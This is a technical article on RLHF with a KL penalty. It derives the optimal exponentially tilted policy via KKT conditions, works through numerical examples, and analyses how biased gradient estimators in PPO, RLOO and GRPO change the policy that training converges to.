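# KL-constrained reward maximisation in RLHF: optimality conditions and biased gradient estimators

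## What problem does RLHF solve when it weighs reward against drift from a reference model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments of the model's responses, fit a scoring function to those judgments, and train the model to earn high scores. Most versions of the method also penalise the model for drifting from its starting version. Weighing score against drift gives an optimisation problem with a single exact solution. But several popular training algorithms use updates whose average direction does not lead to that solution, so they settle on a different model.

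Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the method that later work builds on. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. 5,000 comparisons were enough to make text more cheerful or more descriptive, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's about 86% of the time. The reward in those runs also included a penalty that grew with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the original. Later algorithms differ considerably in how they handle this penalty.

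### Policy, reward and reference model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the sampler draws one, and the process repeats on the longer text until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁, …, y_T is the product of these steps:

π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

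In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. Training changes π by changing the model's parameters, θ. The formulas omit the prompt, but in practice every quantity is also averaged over a large set of prompts.

The reward r(y) is a single number for the whole response. In classic RLHF it comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. For mathematics and code it often comes from a checker instead. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 when a solution's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The optimisation problem has the same form in both cases.

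The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. During training, it is used only to compute the probability it assigns to each response the policy generates.

### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = E_{y∼π}[log π(y)/π_ref(y)]

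Drift is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for B. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities gives a drift of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats.

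Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.223. If the policy assigns B zero probability, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to log 2, or 0.693 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. KL(π‖π_ref) heavily penalises producing responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, but only modestly penalises dropping responses that are likely under it. Most RLHF papers call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, but a few use "reverse" for the other direction, so writing out the arguments is safer.

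For real responses, which may run to thousands of tokens, the divergence splits into a sum. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum of per-token log-ratios. Fix the first t−1 tokens and average the t-th log-ratio over the policy's choice of next token: the result is exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the identity that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use for sequences:

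KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t KL(π(· | y₁…y_{t−1}) ‖ π_ref(· | y₁…y_{t−1})) ]

The expectation is taken over text that the policy generates, so an early token affects how much drift the later ones add. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats of drift on their sentiment task, with continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. At that target, the tuned model gives its own tokens about 1.5 times the probability that the original model gives them, in geometric average.

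Training code can't sum over all responses because there are infinitely many strings, so it samples responses from the policy and averages their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this average is correct in expectation but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true divergence never is. For example, response B above has a log-ratio of −0.916. The plain log-ratio is one of three common one-sample estimates, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3.

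### Two statements of the problem

One way to limit drift is to set a budget, ε, and look for the best policy within it:

maximise E_{y∼π}[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the problem in this form, with the drift averaged over prompts. The other way is to put a price on drift, the multiplier β, and subtract the cost:

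maximise E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Most training code uses the penalised version, and the two-response example shows how it relates to the budgeted one. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With a budget of 0.193 nats, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.8, because any higher probability would exceed the budget. The penalised problem has the same solution when β is about 0.72. Its optimum, called the exponential tilt, multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Lowering β increases both reward and drift.

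RLHF limits drift from the reference model partly because the reward is usually wrong somewhere. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As a policy trained against a proxy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad and colleagues derive a similar limit from theory. In their model, the amount of drift that is worthwhile grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Even a perfect reward would not remove the need for a limit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that pure reward maximisation has a degenerate optimum, which puts all probability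 on the single highest-scoring response. In practice this collapse appears as lost fluency and diversity, and they list cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

It is less clear how much the explicit penalty contributes. Gao and colleagues found that it produced no measurable gain in gold score at a given drift and acted much like stopping the run early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the KL penalty to a reference model as the most popular control in RLHF as of 2026. But checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that several recent recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models, have dropped the penalty. Drift is still useful to measure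 in such training. The same lecture cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence from the initial model to the trained one, KL(π_ref‖π), predicted how much the model had forgotten of earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

### The policy gradient

Training raises the objective by small steps along its gradient with respect to θ. For the reward part, the gradient is

∇E_{y∼π}[r(y)] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y)

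In this form the sum is no use to a sampler, because it is not an average over the policy's responses. The log-derivative step repairs that. By the chain rule ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting gives the policy gradient:

∇E_{y∼π}[r(y)] = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E_{y∼π}[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

We can now draw responses, multiply each one's reward by ∇log π(y), and average the results. The vector ∇log π(y), called the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable. The reward is used only as a number, so it doesn't have to be differentiated, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 works as well as a neural network.

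The score function has mean zero under the policy, because probabilities always sum to one:

E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Two consequences matter for everything that follows in RLHF. The first concerns the KL penalty. Its log-ratio itself depends on θ, so the product rule gives two terms: one with ∇π(y) multiplying the log-ratio, and one equal to the mean of the score function. The second term vanishes, which leaves

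∇[E r − β KL(π‖π_ref)] = E_{y∼π}[ (r(y) − β log π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

We can therefore treat the log-ratio as a fixed number inside the reward, and the average update is still the exact gradient. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) calls the bracketed quantity the KL-shaped reward.

We can also subtract a baseline from the reward. If b does not depend on the sampled response, then E[b ∇log π(y)] = b · 0 = 0, so replacing r(y) with r(y) − b leaves the average update unchanged, as Lambert explains. It does change how widely individual updates scatter around that average. In the two-response example, let π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for a single parameter θ, with π(A) still at 0.8. The score function is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The single-sample updates for the reward part alone are as follows.

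| Baseline b | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |

The average update is the same in every row. The mean reward, 0.8, is the standard baseline. It is a poor choice here, but it prevents a constant added to every reward from changing the individual updates. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the problem unchanged, but without a baseline the update becomes 20.2 for A and −80 for B, although the average is still 0.16.

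### Bias and variance

A gradient estimator is a rule that turns sampled responses into an update ĝ. Its bias is E[ĝ] − ∇J, the difference between the average update and the gradient of the stated objective J. Its variance is E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖², the average squared distance between an update and the average update. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero, whatever its variance.

Averaging over n independent samples divides a gradient estimator's variance by n but leaves its bias unchanged. Tang and Munos show this in a small problem where they can compute the exact KL gradient: as n grows, the error of the correct estimator keeps falling, while the errors of two biased ones level off. Taking small steps over a long run also averages out much of the noise, but the bias shifts the update in the same direction each time the policy returns to the same point.

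Reinforcement learning researchers have often accepted some bias in return for lower variance, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether doing so helps in RLHF. They varied λ, which controls how much training relies on a learned prediction of future reward instead of the reward actually received. At λ = 1 the estimator has no bias and the most variance. On models based on Llama-7B, λ = 1 produced the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. They suggest that variance is lower than in robotics or games because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. The experiment concerns bias in the reward part of the gradient and does not establish how much harm bias in the KL part would do.

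### Where three algorithms put the KL term

An algorithm can subtract a KL estimate from the reward as a fixed number ("in reward"), or add it to the loss and differentiate it ("in loss"). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort the main algorithms by this choice in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several limited steps on each batch of responses. A second network, trained alongside the policy, provides the baseline. PPO includes the KL term in the reward for each token.

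REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) draws several responses to each prompt. Each response's baseline is the mean reward of the others. RLOO also includes the KL term in the reward, as a single sum over the whole response.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's value network and scores each response against the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss because, according to *DeepSeekMath*, this makes the group scores simpler to calculate.

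## What conditions must the best policy satisfy?

PPO, RLOO and GRPO treat the KL term differently, but all three balance expected reward against divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, we can solve for the optimal policy exactly before choosing an algorithm. We can then compare the policy from any training run with this solution.

For a single prompt, a cap on length makes the set of possible responses finite, so a policy is a list of probabilities, one per response. These probabilities must be nonnegative, sum to one, and keep the drift within the budget ε. We can leave out any response that has zero probability under the reference model, since giving it positive probability would make the drift infinite.

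The usual way to handle constraints is to build them into the objective, each with its own weight, or multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β [KL(π‖π_ref) − ε] − ν [Σ_y π(y) − 1] + Σ_y μ(y) π(y)

Here β is the multiplier on drift, ν is the multiplier on the sum of the probabilities, and each response y has its own multiplier μ(y) for the requirement that π(y) be nonnegative.

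### The four KKT conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the extension of "the gradient is zero" to problems with constraints. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list four of them for a general problem. For this one they become:

| Condition | Form in this problem |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε, Σ_y π(y) = 1, π(y) ≥ 0 |
| Non-negative multipliers | β ≥ 0, μ(y) ≥ 0 |
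| Complementary slackness | β [KL(π‖π_ref) − ε] = 0, μ(y) π(y) = 0 |
| Stationarity | r(y) − β [log π(y)/π_ref(y) + 1] − ν + μ(y) = 0 |

The feasibility condition restates the constraints. The sign condition requires β and μ(y) to be non-negative because they belong to inequality constraints; a negative β would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The multiplier ν belongs to an equality constraint, so it can have either sign. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) lists ν among the non-negative multipliers for the same system. That restriction is unnecessary, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers ν by that constant without changing the best policy.

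By complementary slackness, a multiplier can be positive only where its constraint is tight. So β is zero unless the policy uses the whole budget, and μ(y) is zero unless the response y has zero probability. Differentiating L with respect to π(y) gives the stationarity condition. The extra 1 in the bracket comes from differentiating the logarithm in the KL divergence, which gives 1/π(y), and multiplying by the π(y) in front of it.

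### Why the conditions are necessary and sufficient

When the KL budget is positive, a policy is optimal if and only if it meets the KKT conditions, which is not true of optimisation problems in general. Expected reward is linear in π and KL drift is convex in π, so an equal mixture of two policies has the average of their expected rewards, and its drift is at most the average of their drifts. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that for problems of this kind, any point meeting the conditions is optimal.

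The converse requires Slater's condition, which holds if at least one policy has drift strictly below the budget. Gölz and colleagues note that the reference model is such a policy for any positive budget, because its drift is zero. So for ε > 0, a policy is optimal if and only if there are multipliers that, together with the policy, satisfy the four conditions.

Without spare room in the budget, an optimal policy can fail the stationarity condition. If the budget is exactly zero, the reference model is the only feasible policy, so it is optimal. But stationarity at π_ref reduces to r(y) = β + ν for every response, which no multipliers can satisfy unless all the rewards are equal. Gölz and colleagues cover this case by allowing β = ∞.

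### The equal-value condition

If β is positive, the best policy gives every response positive probability, as Lee (2020) explains in *Advanced Policies*. If a response has zero probability, moving a small amount δ to it from another response improves the penalised objective by about −βδ log δ through the logarithm in the KL term, while every other change is proportional to δ. As δ shrinks, −log δ grows without limit, so a small enough transfer always improves the objective. Because every response therefore has positive probability under the best policy, complementary slackness makes every μ(y) zero.

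This depends on using the KL divergence. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) keeps μ(y) in its equations because it also covers other divergences, under which the best policy can give some actions zero probability.

With μ(y) gone, stationarity rearranges to

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = V for every response y

where V stands for ν + β. This is the equal-value condition. The left side is a response's reward minus a charge for how far the policy has raised its probability above the reference (or plus a credit for how far it has lowered it). Call this the response's value. If two responses had different values, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the penalised objective, so the policy could not be the best one.

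Averaging the left side over responses sampled from the policy gives V = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), so the common value V is also the maximum of the penalised objective.

Brekelmans and colleagues derive the same condition from a game in which an adversary may lower the reward of some actions and raise that of others, within limits that depend on the penalty. Under a KL penalty, the adversary's worst choice for the policy is to subtract exactly β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from each reward. At the optimum, every action then has the same modified reward, so changing the action probabilities brings no improvement. They use this equality to certify optimal policies in a grid-world task, and any small problem can be checked the same way by computing the modified rewards and seeing whether they are equal.

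### The exponential tilt

Solving the equal-value condition for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(−V/β). The probabilities must sum to one, which determines V:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and V = β log Z

This is the exponential tilt. There is also a proof that needs no multipliers. Rewrite log π_ref(y) as log π*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z and substitute it into the penalised objective. For any policy π whatever,

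E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the last term is exactly how far any other policy falls short of the maximum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for finite sets, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the same rewriting to minimise a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) extends the result to infinitely many responses, provided that Z is finite. Z is always finite when the reward has an upper limit, as with a checker that returns 0 or 1, even if response length is not capped.

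The formula is much older than RLHF. Dymetman traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and work on control theory from the 2000s, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For any two responses a and b, dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. Under a 0-or-1 reward, every correct solution to a problem becomes more likely by the same factor, so a correct solution that was ten times rarer than another stays ten times rarer. The exact optimum does not collapse onto one response, which pure reward maximisation allows.

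The optimal policy's ranking of responses also depends on the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use the pairwise formula to show that the optimum can give more probability to the worse of two responses if the reference model favours it strongly enough. They consider this the correct result of the trade-off in the objective, not a failure of RLHF. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, bounds how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. If all rewards lie between −B and B, each response's probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2B/β), and a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy.

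### Three answers worked in full

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model almost never gives the best one, A, and usually gives the worst one, C. The calculation below uses β = 0.2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability π_ref | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Reward r | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exp(r/β) | 148.41 | 12.18 | 1 |
| π_ref · exp(r/β) | 1.484 | 2.315 | 0.800 |
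| Best policy π* | 0.323 | 0.503 | 0.174 |
| Charge β log(π*/π_ref) | 0.695 | 0.195 | −0.305 |
| Value: r minus charge | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The three products sum to Z = 4.599, and dividing each by Z gives the policy. Its expected reward is 0.323 × 1 + 0.503 × 0.5 = 0.574, up from 0.105 under the reference model, and its drift is 1.346 nats. The two formulas for V also give the common value, since 0.2 × log 4.599 and 0.574 − 0.2 × 1.346 both equal 0.305.

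At β = 0.2, answer A becomes 32 times as likely as it was under the reference model but remains less likely than B, although its reward is twice as high. Yang and colleagues describe this effect. The reference model favours B over A by a factor of 19, and the reward difference of 0.5 raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of only exp(2.5), or about 12.2. A becomes more likely than B once β falls below about 0.17.

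A reward-seeking policy drifts furthest by always answering A, which uses −log 0.01 = 4.605 nats of the budget. A larger budget doesn't bind, so complementary slackness sets β to zero. Stationarity then becomes r(y) + μ(y) = ν, and its solution is ν = 1 with μ = (0, 0.5, 1). The non-negativity constraints, which didn't bind for any positive β, now keep the probabilities of B and C at zero.

In general, a KL budget stops binding once it reaches −log p, where p is the total reference probability of the highest-reward responses. If the reference model solves a maths problem 30% of the time, p is 0.3, and a budget of about 1.2 nats is enough to solve it every time. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same pattern for a constraint on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's responses may depart from a target mix. The multiplier is positive and the policy uses the whole allowance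 until the allowance reaches a threshold, above which the constraint has no effect.

### When the penalty and the budget give the same policy

Gölz and colleagues prove that the penalised and budgeted problems have the same solutions, a result they describe as standard. Any policy that is best for a penalty β is also best for a budget equal to its drift. Conversely, the best policy for any budget ε is also best for some penalty β between zero and infinity.

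Going from penalty to budget takes two lines, which Lee gives in a slightly more general setting. Let π_β maximise the penalised objective, and let π be any policy with no more drift than π_β. Since π scores no higher on the penalised objective,

E_π[r] ≤ E_{π_β}[r] + β [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_β‖π_ref)] ≤ E_{π_β}[r]

because the square bracket is zero or negative. So no policy within that drift earns more. The argument uses only β ≥ 0 and works for any collection of policies, including those that a particular network can produce.

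To go from a budget to a penalty, we also need to know that a suitable β exists. Gölz and colleagues rely on Slater's condition and convexity to show this. In the earlier example with two responses, the equal-value condition gives β directly: 1 − 0.470β = 0.916β, so β = 0.72.

The β that corresponds to a given ε depends on the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten, so a β that limited drift to one nat with one reward model may allow several nats with another. This is one reason some training code adjusts β during the run.

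### β as the slope of the frontier

The reward-KL frontier is the highest expected reward attainable at each level of drift. Each positive β selects one point on it. For the three answers:

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.010, 0.190, 0.800 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.024, 0.275, 0.701 | 0.161 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.053, 0.371, 0.575 | 0.239 | 0.148 |
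| 0.2 | 0.323, 0.503, 0.174 | 0.574 | 1.346 |
| 0.1 | 0.884, 0.113, 0.003 | 0.940 | 3.884 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.605 |

The returns diminish. The first 1.35 nats add 0.469 to the reward, and the remaining 3.26 nats add 0.426.

At each point β is the slope of the frontier, the reward gained per extra nat. To see this, write s = 1/β and move along the path of tilts by raising s. The derivative of log Z with respect to s is the expected reward under π*, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under π*. Drift is s E[r] − log Z. Differentiating these expressions, as Lee does, gives

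dE[r]/ds = Var[r] and dKL/ds = s · Var[r]

The ratio of the two derivatives is dE[r]/dKL = 1/s = β. Both derivatives are positive unless the reward is constant, so lowering β otherwise raises both expected reward and drift. As a check, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.19 in the example raises the expected reward by 0.0309 and the drift by 0.1585 nats. The reward gain is therefore 0.195 per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

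Boyd and Vandenberghe show that in any convex problem, a multiplier is likewise the rate at which the best attainable objective changes as its constraint loosens. They also prove a global version, which here becomes E_π[r] ≤ V + β KL(π‖π_ref) for every policy π. Plotted against drift, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the frontier at π* and lies on or above it everywhere else, and V is the line's height at zero drift. The solution at β = 0.2 alone therefore shows that no policy with a drift of 2 nats can have an expected reward above 0.305 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.705.

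Dymetman shows that the tilted policy also has the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy of all policies with the same expected reward. A small increase in expected reward raises this minimum divergence by about 1/β nats per unit of reward. At β = 0.2, increasing the expected reward by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.05 nats.

### A budget for each prompt or for the average

Training covers many prompts, and the constraint can apply to each prompt or to the average over prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states the problem over the joint distribution of prompts and responses. Because training does not change the distribution of prompts, the joint KL divergence equals the average of the per-prompt divergences.

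When the KL budget is averaged over prompts, each prompt has its own tilt, Z and V, but all prompts share one multiplier, β. Lee notes that a shared β generally gives a different drift in each state, and each prompt corresponds to a state here. The policy drifts most where drift raises reward the most, up to the point where expected reward rises by β per extra nat on every prompt where responses differ in reward. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy does not drift on that prompt.

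A budget for each prompt reverses the arrangement. Every prompt has the same limit, and the multiplier differs from prompt to prompt.

To compare them, suppose that half of the prompts are like the three-answer example and half have two responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.2 the drifts are 1.346 and 0.653 nats, which average 1.00, and the average reward is 0.784. If each prompt is instead limited to 1 nat, the two-response prompts reach the full reward at 0.693 nats, so the rest of their limit is unused and their β is zero. For the three-answer prompts, the limit raises β to about 0.23 and cuts the reward to 0.50, so the average reward falls to 0.75.

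For the same nominal limit, a KL budget averaged over prompts allows at least as much reward as a budget applied to each prompt, but the policy's divergence on some prompts may far exceed the average. A single penalty coefficient in training code corresponds to the averaged budget. Guaranteeing a limit on every prompt requires a separate multiplier for each prompt or a different constraint.

### What remains for a neural network

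Everything so far assumes that we can choose the probability of each response freely. A training run chooses the network's parameters θ instead, and the probabilities follow from them. When the budget binds, and ∇KL is not zero at the solution, the stationarity condition in parameter space is

∇E_π[r] = β ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

By the policy gradient formula, this is equivalent to E_{y∼π}[(r(y) − β log π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)] = 0. The condition holds if every response has the same value V, because the score function has mean zero. It can also hold when the values differ, as long as the differences are uncorrelated, over the policy's samples, with each component of the score function. This gives one equation per parameter. Even a model with billions of parameters has far fewer equations than possible responses, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² continuations of 24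 tokens.

The two conditions agree when each response has its own free parameter. Suppose this parameter is a logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. The score function's component for response a is 1 − π(a) when a is sampled and −π(a) otherwise. Substituting this into the gradient gives a component equal to π(a) times the difference between a's value and the average value, so the gradient vanishes only when all the values are equal.

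If the policy family is restricted, the gradient can vanish at a policy that is worse than the true optimum. In the three-answer example, suppose a single parameter moves probability between A and the other two answers but keeps B and C in their original proportion of 19 to 80. At β = 0.2 the gradient vanishes at (0.481, 0.100, 0.419), where the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) is 0.225 for A, 0.629 for B and 0.129 for C. Moving probability from C to B would improve the objective, but the parameter can't do that. Compared with the true optimum, this policy earns less reward (0.531 against 0.574) and has a larger KL divergence from the reference (1.529 nats against 1.346).

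Large language models are much more flexible, and theorists often assume that they can produce the best distribution for every prompt at once. Gölz and colleagues in effect assume this by treating one prompt at a time. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so an update that improves one response also changes others.

A stationary point is no longer guaranteed to be optimal either. Lee proves that a closely related entropy-regularised objective has no local maximum over full-support policies apart from the global one, but adds that a restricted neural parameterisation can still create other stationary points. Similarly, *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, notes that its problem is convex over response distributions but generally non-convex in a transformer's weights. Its main theorem shows that the difference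 between the best constrained value and the value the multiplier method can reach depends chiefly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and vanishes if the approximation is perfect. The theorem concerns the best achievable values, so it doesn't ensure that gradient steps will find them. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves extending its guarantees to parameterised policies for future work, because the problem can become non-convex.

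By the same two-line argument, a network with the highest penalised score in its class still has the highest reward of any network in that class with no more drift. But some budgets may no longer have a matching β. Suppose a model can reach only three policies, with drifts of 0, 1 and 2 nats and rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. For a budget of 1 nat, the best policy has a reward of 0.2. Under a penalty, that policy beats the reference only if β is below 0.2, and it beats the 2-nat policy only if β is above 0.8, so no β selects it. This cannot happen when all distributions are available, because an equal mixture of the 0-nat and 2-nat policies has a reward of 0.5 and a drift of at most 1 nat. Averaging the weights of two networks does not, in general, produce such a mixture.

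Where ∇E[r] = β∇KL, β keeps its local meaning, because any small change in the parameters changes the expected reward by β times the change in KL, to first order. An algorithm that drives its average update to zero reaches such a point only if that average is the gradient of the objective it is meant to maximise.

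## When does a biased gradient change the solution, and when is it harmless?

A training algorithm whose average update differs from the gradient of its objective can still settle at the optimum, the exponential tilt, if the average update is zero there. Otherwise, the policy moves away from the tilt and settles elsewhere or doesn't settle at all.

### The resting-point test

A training step adds ηĝ to the parameters, where η is the step size and ĝ the sampled update. Write F(θ) = E[ĝ] for the expected update. With small steps the policy barely changes while the noise averages out, so the parameters approximately follow

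dθ/dt = F(θ)

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) analyses RLHF in this limit because developers typically use small learning rates. The parameters can rest only where F(θ) = 0, so we test an algorithm by substituting the KKT policy into F and checking whether the result is zero. Cao, Yuan and Xie (*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, 2026) call an update "consistent" if it passes this test. They note that consistency is weaker than unbiasedness, since a consistent update may differ from the true gradient at every other policy.

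The test is easy to apply when each response has its own softmax logit. Most of the expected updates in RLHF have the form E_{y∼π}[w(y) ∇log π(y)], where w(y) is the weight that the algorithm gives to response y. As with the exact gradient, the component for response a is

F_a = π(a) [w(a) − w̄], with w̄ = Σ_y π(y) w(y)

If every response has positive probability, F is zero exactly when all the weights are equal. For an unbiased estimator, w(y) is the response's value, so equal weights mean equal values, and the KKT policy is the only full-support policy where F is zero. A biased estimator has different weights, and setting them equal and solving for π gives the policy where its F is zero.

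Full support matters because F contains the factor π(a), so F is also zero for a policy that always gives the same answer, however bad that answer is. A policy with finite logits can't be exactly deterministic, but it can get close. A zero of F can also repel the policy. For example, reversing the sign of F leaves its zeros in place but makes training move away from the optimum.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) tested this kind of prediction on a 9-billion-parameter model. The model answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so its logits gave the whole policy. In each of the 12 runs that had a formula for the resting policy, the absolute differences between the four final probabilities and their predicted values summed to at most 0.018. The runs had no KL penalty and only four possible answers, so they support the method of prediction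 more than any particular claim about RLHF.

### Scaling the whole gradient

If F = c∇J for a positive number c, then F is zero exactly where ∇J is zero. Such a factor commonly comes from a baseline that includes the response's own reward. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that subtracting the mean reward of a batch of B responses, instead of the mean of the other B − 1, multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/B. For a batch of eight the factor is 7/8, and multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 cancels it.

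The factor can also be a symmetric positive definite matrix M, meaning that vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. For example, M = diag(2, ½) turns the gradient (g₁, g₂) into (2g₁, g₂/2), which is zero only if g₁ and g₂ are both zero. The objective still rises along M∇J, at the rate ∇Jᵀ M ∇J. Schwab cautions that an adaptive optimiser with momentum need not move in such a direction.

Multiplying each prompt's gradient ∇J_x by a positive factor c_x is harmless when the policy is a table of probabilities, because each prompt still reaches its own optimum. In a network, prompts share parameters, so training stops where Σ_x c_x ∇J_x = 0, which gives more weight to prompts with larger factors.

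Even a separate factor for each response can be harmless. At the KKT policy, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − V is zero for every response, so any weighted sum of these terms is also zero. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds a training method on this by fitting the equal-value condition with least squares. The method's gradient lacks a likelihood ratio that the exact gradient has, but both have the same solution if the model can represent the target policy. Otherwise the solutions may differ, because the exact gradient minimises KL(π‖π*), while the regression minimises the average squared value of log(π/π*) over the sampled responses.

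### Scaling only the reward or only the penalty

Multiplying only the reward part by c gives the resting condition

c∇E[r] = β∇KL, or ∇E[r] = (β/c)∇KL

Multiplying every reward by c changes the KL multiplier from β to β/c, so the optimal policy is at a different point on the reward-KL frontier from the one the developer chose. Multiplying only the KL part by c changes the multiplier to cβ.

The own-reward baseline has this effect when the KL term is in the loss. If an algorithm subtracts the group mean from each reward and adds an exact KL gradient separately, the baseline multiplies the reward part of the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of responses per group. The KL part doesn't change, so the effective KL multiplier is βK/(K − 1), which is a seventh larger than β for groups of eight and twice β for groups of two. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's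 rewards also scales only the reward part, by an amount that changes with the policy.

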